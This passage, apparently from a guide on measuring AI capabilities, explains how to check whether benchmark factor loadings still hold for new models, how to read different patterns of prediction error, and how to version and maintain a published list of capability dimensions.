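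Old loadings also need testing on new models, by predicting each benchmark score from the model's other scores, as in the test that leaves out one family. Different patterns of error point to different causes:

| Errors on new models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Small, even though scores are much higher | Abilities have risen and the old loadings still work |
| The same size at every level of ability, on one benchmark | The benchmark has become easier for other reasons, such as leaked questions |
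| Larger for models further from average in reasoning | The benchmark's loading on reasoning has changed |
| Correlated across several related tasks | A factor is missing or has split |

In the example where a loading rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the old prediction is 0.5 too low for a model with a reasoning level of 1, 1.0 too low for a model at 2, and 0.5 too high for a model at −1. These errors could average to zero across all the models, so an analyst who checked only the average could miss the change. If two factors have merged, the old loadings may still predict well, so the analyst should also check whether any factor scores have become almost perfectly correlated.

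The organisation should give each published list of dimensions a version number. Version 1.1 might update some loadings, while version 2.0 might add a computer-use dimension or combine maths and coding. It should publish profiles under both the old and new versions for at least one generation of models, so users can tell differences between models from differences caused by the new list. Companies that wrote job requirements using version 1 would then know whether to convert their numbers or rate the jobs again.

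A dimension shouldn't disappear from the list merely because current models no longer differ on it. The organisation can keep a short test with a minimum score, and restore the full scale if a later model fails.
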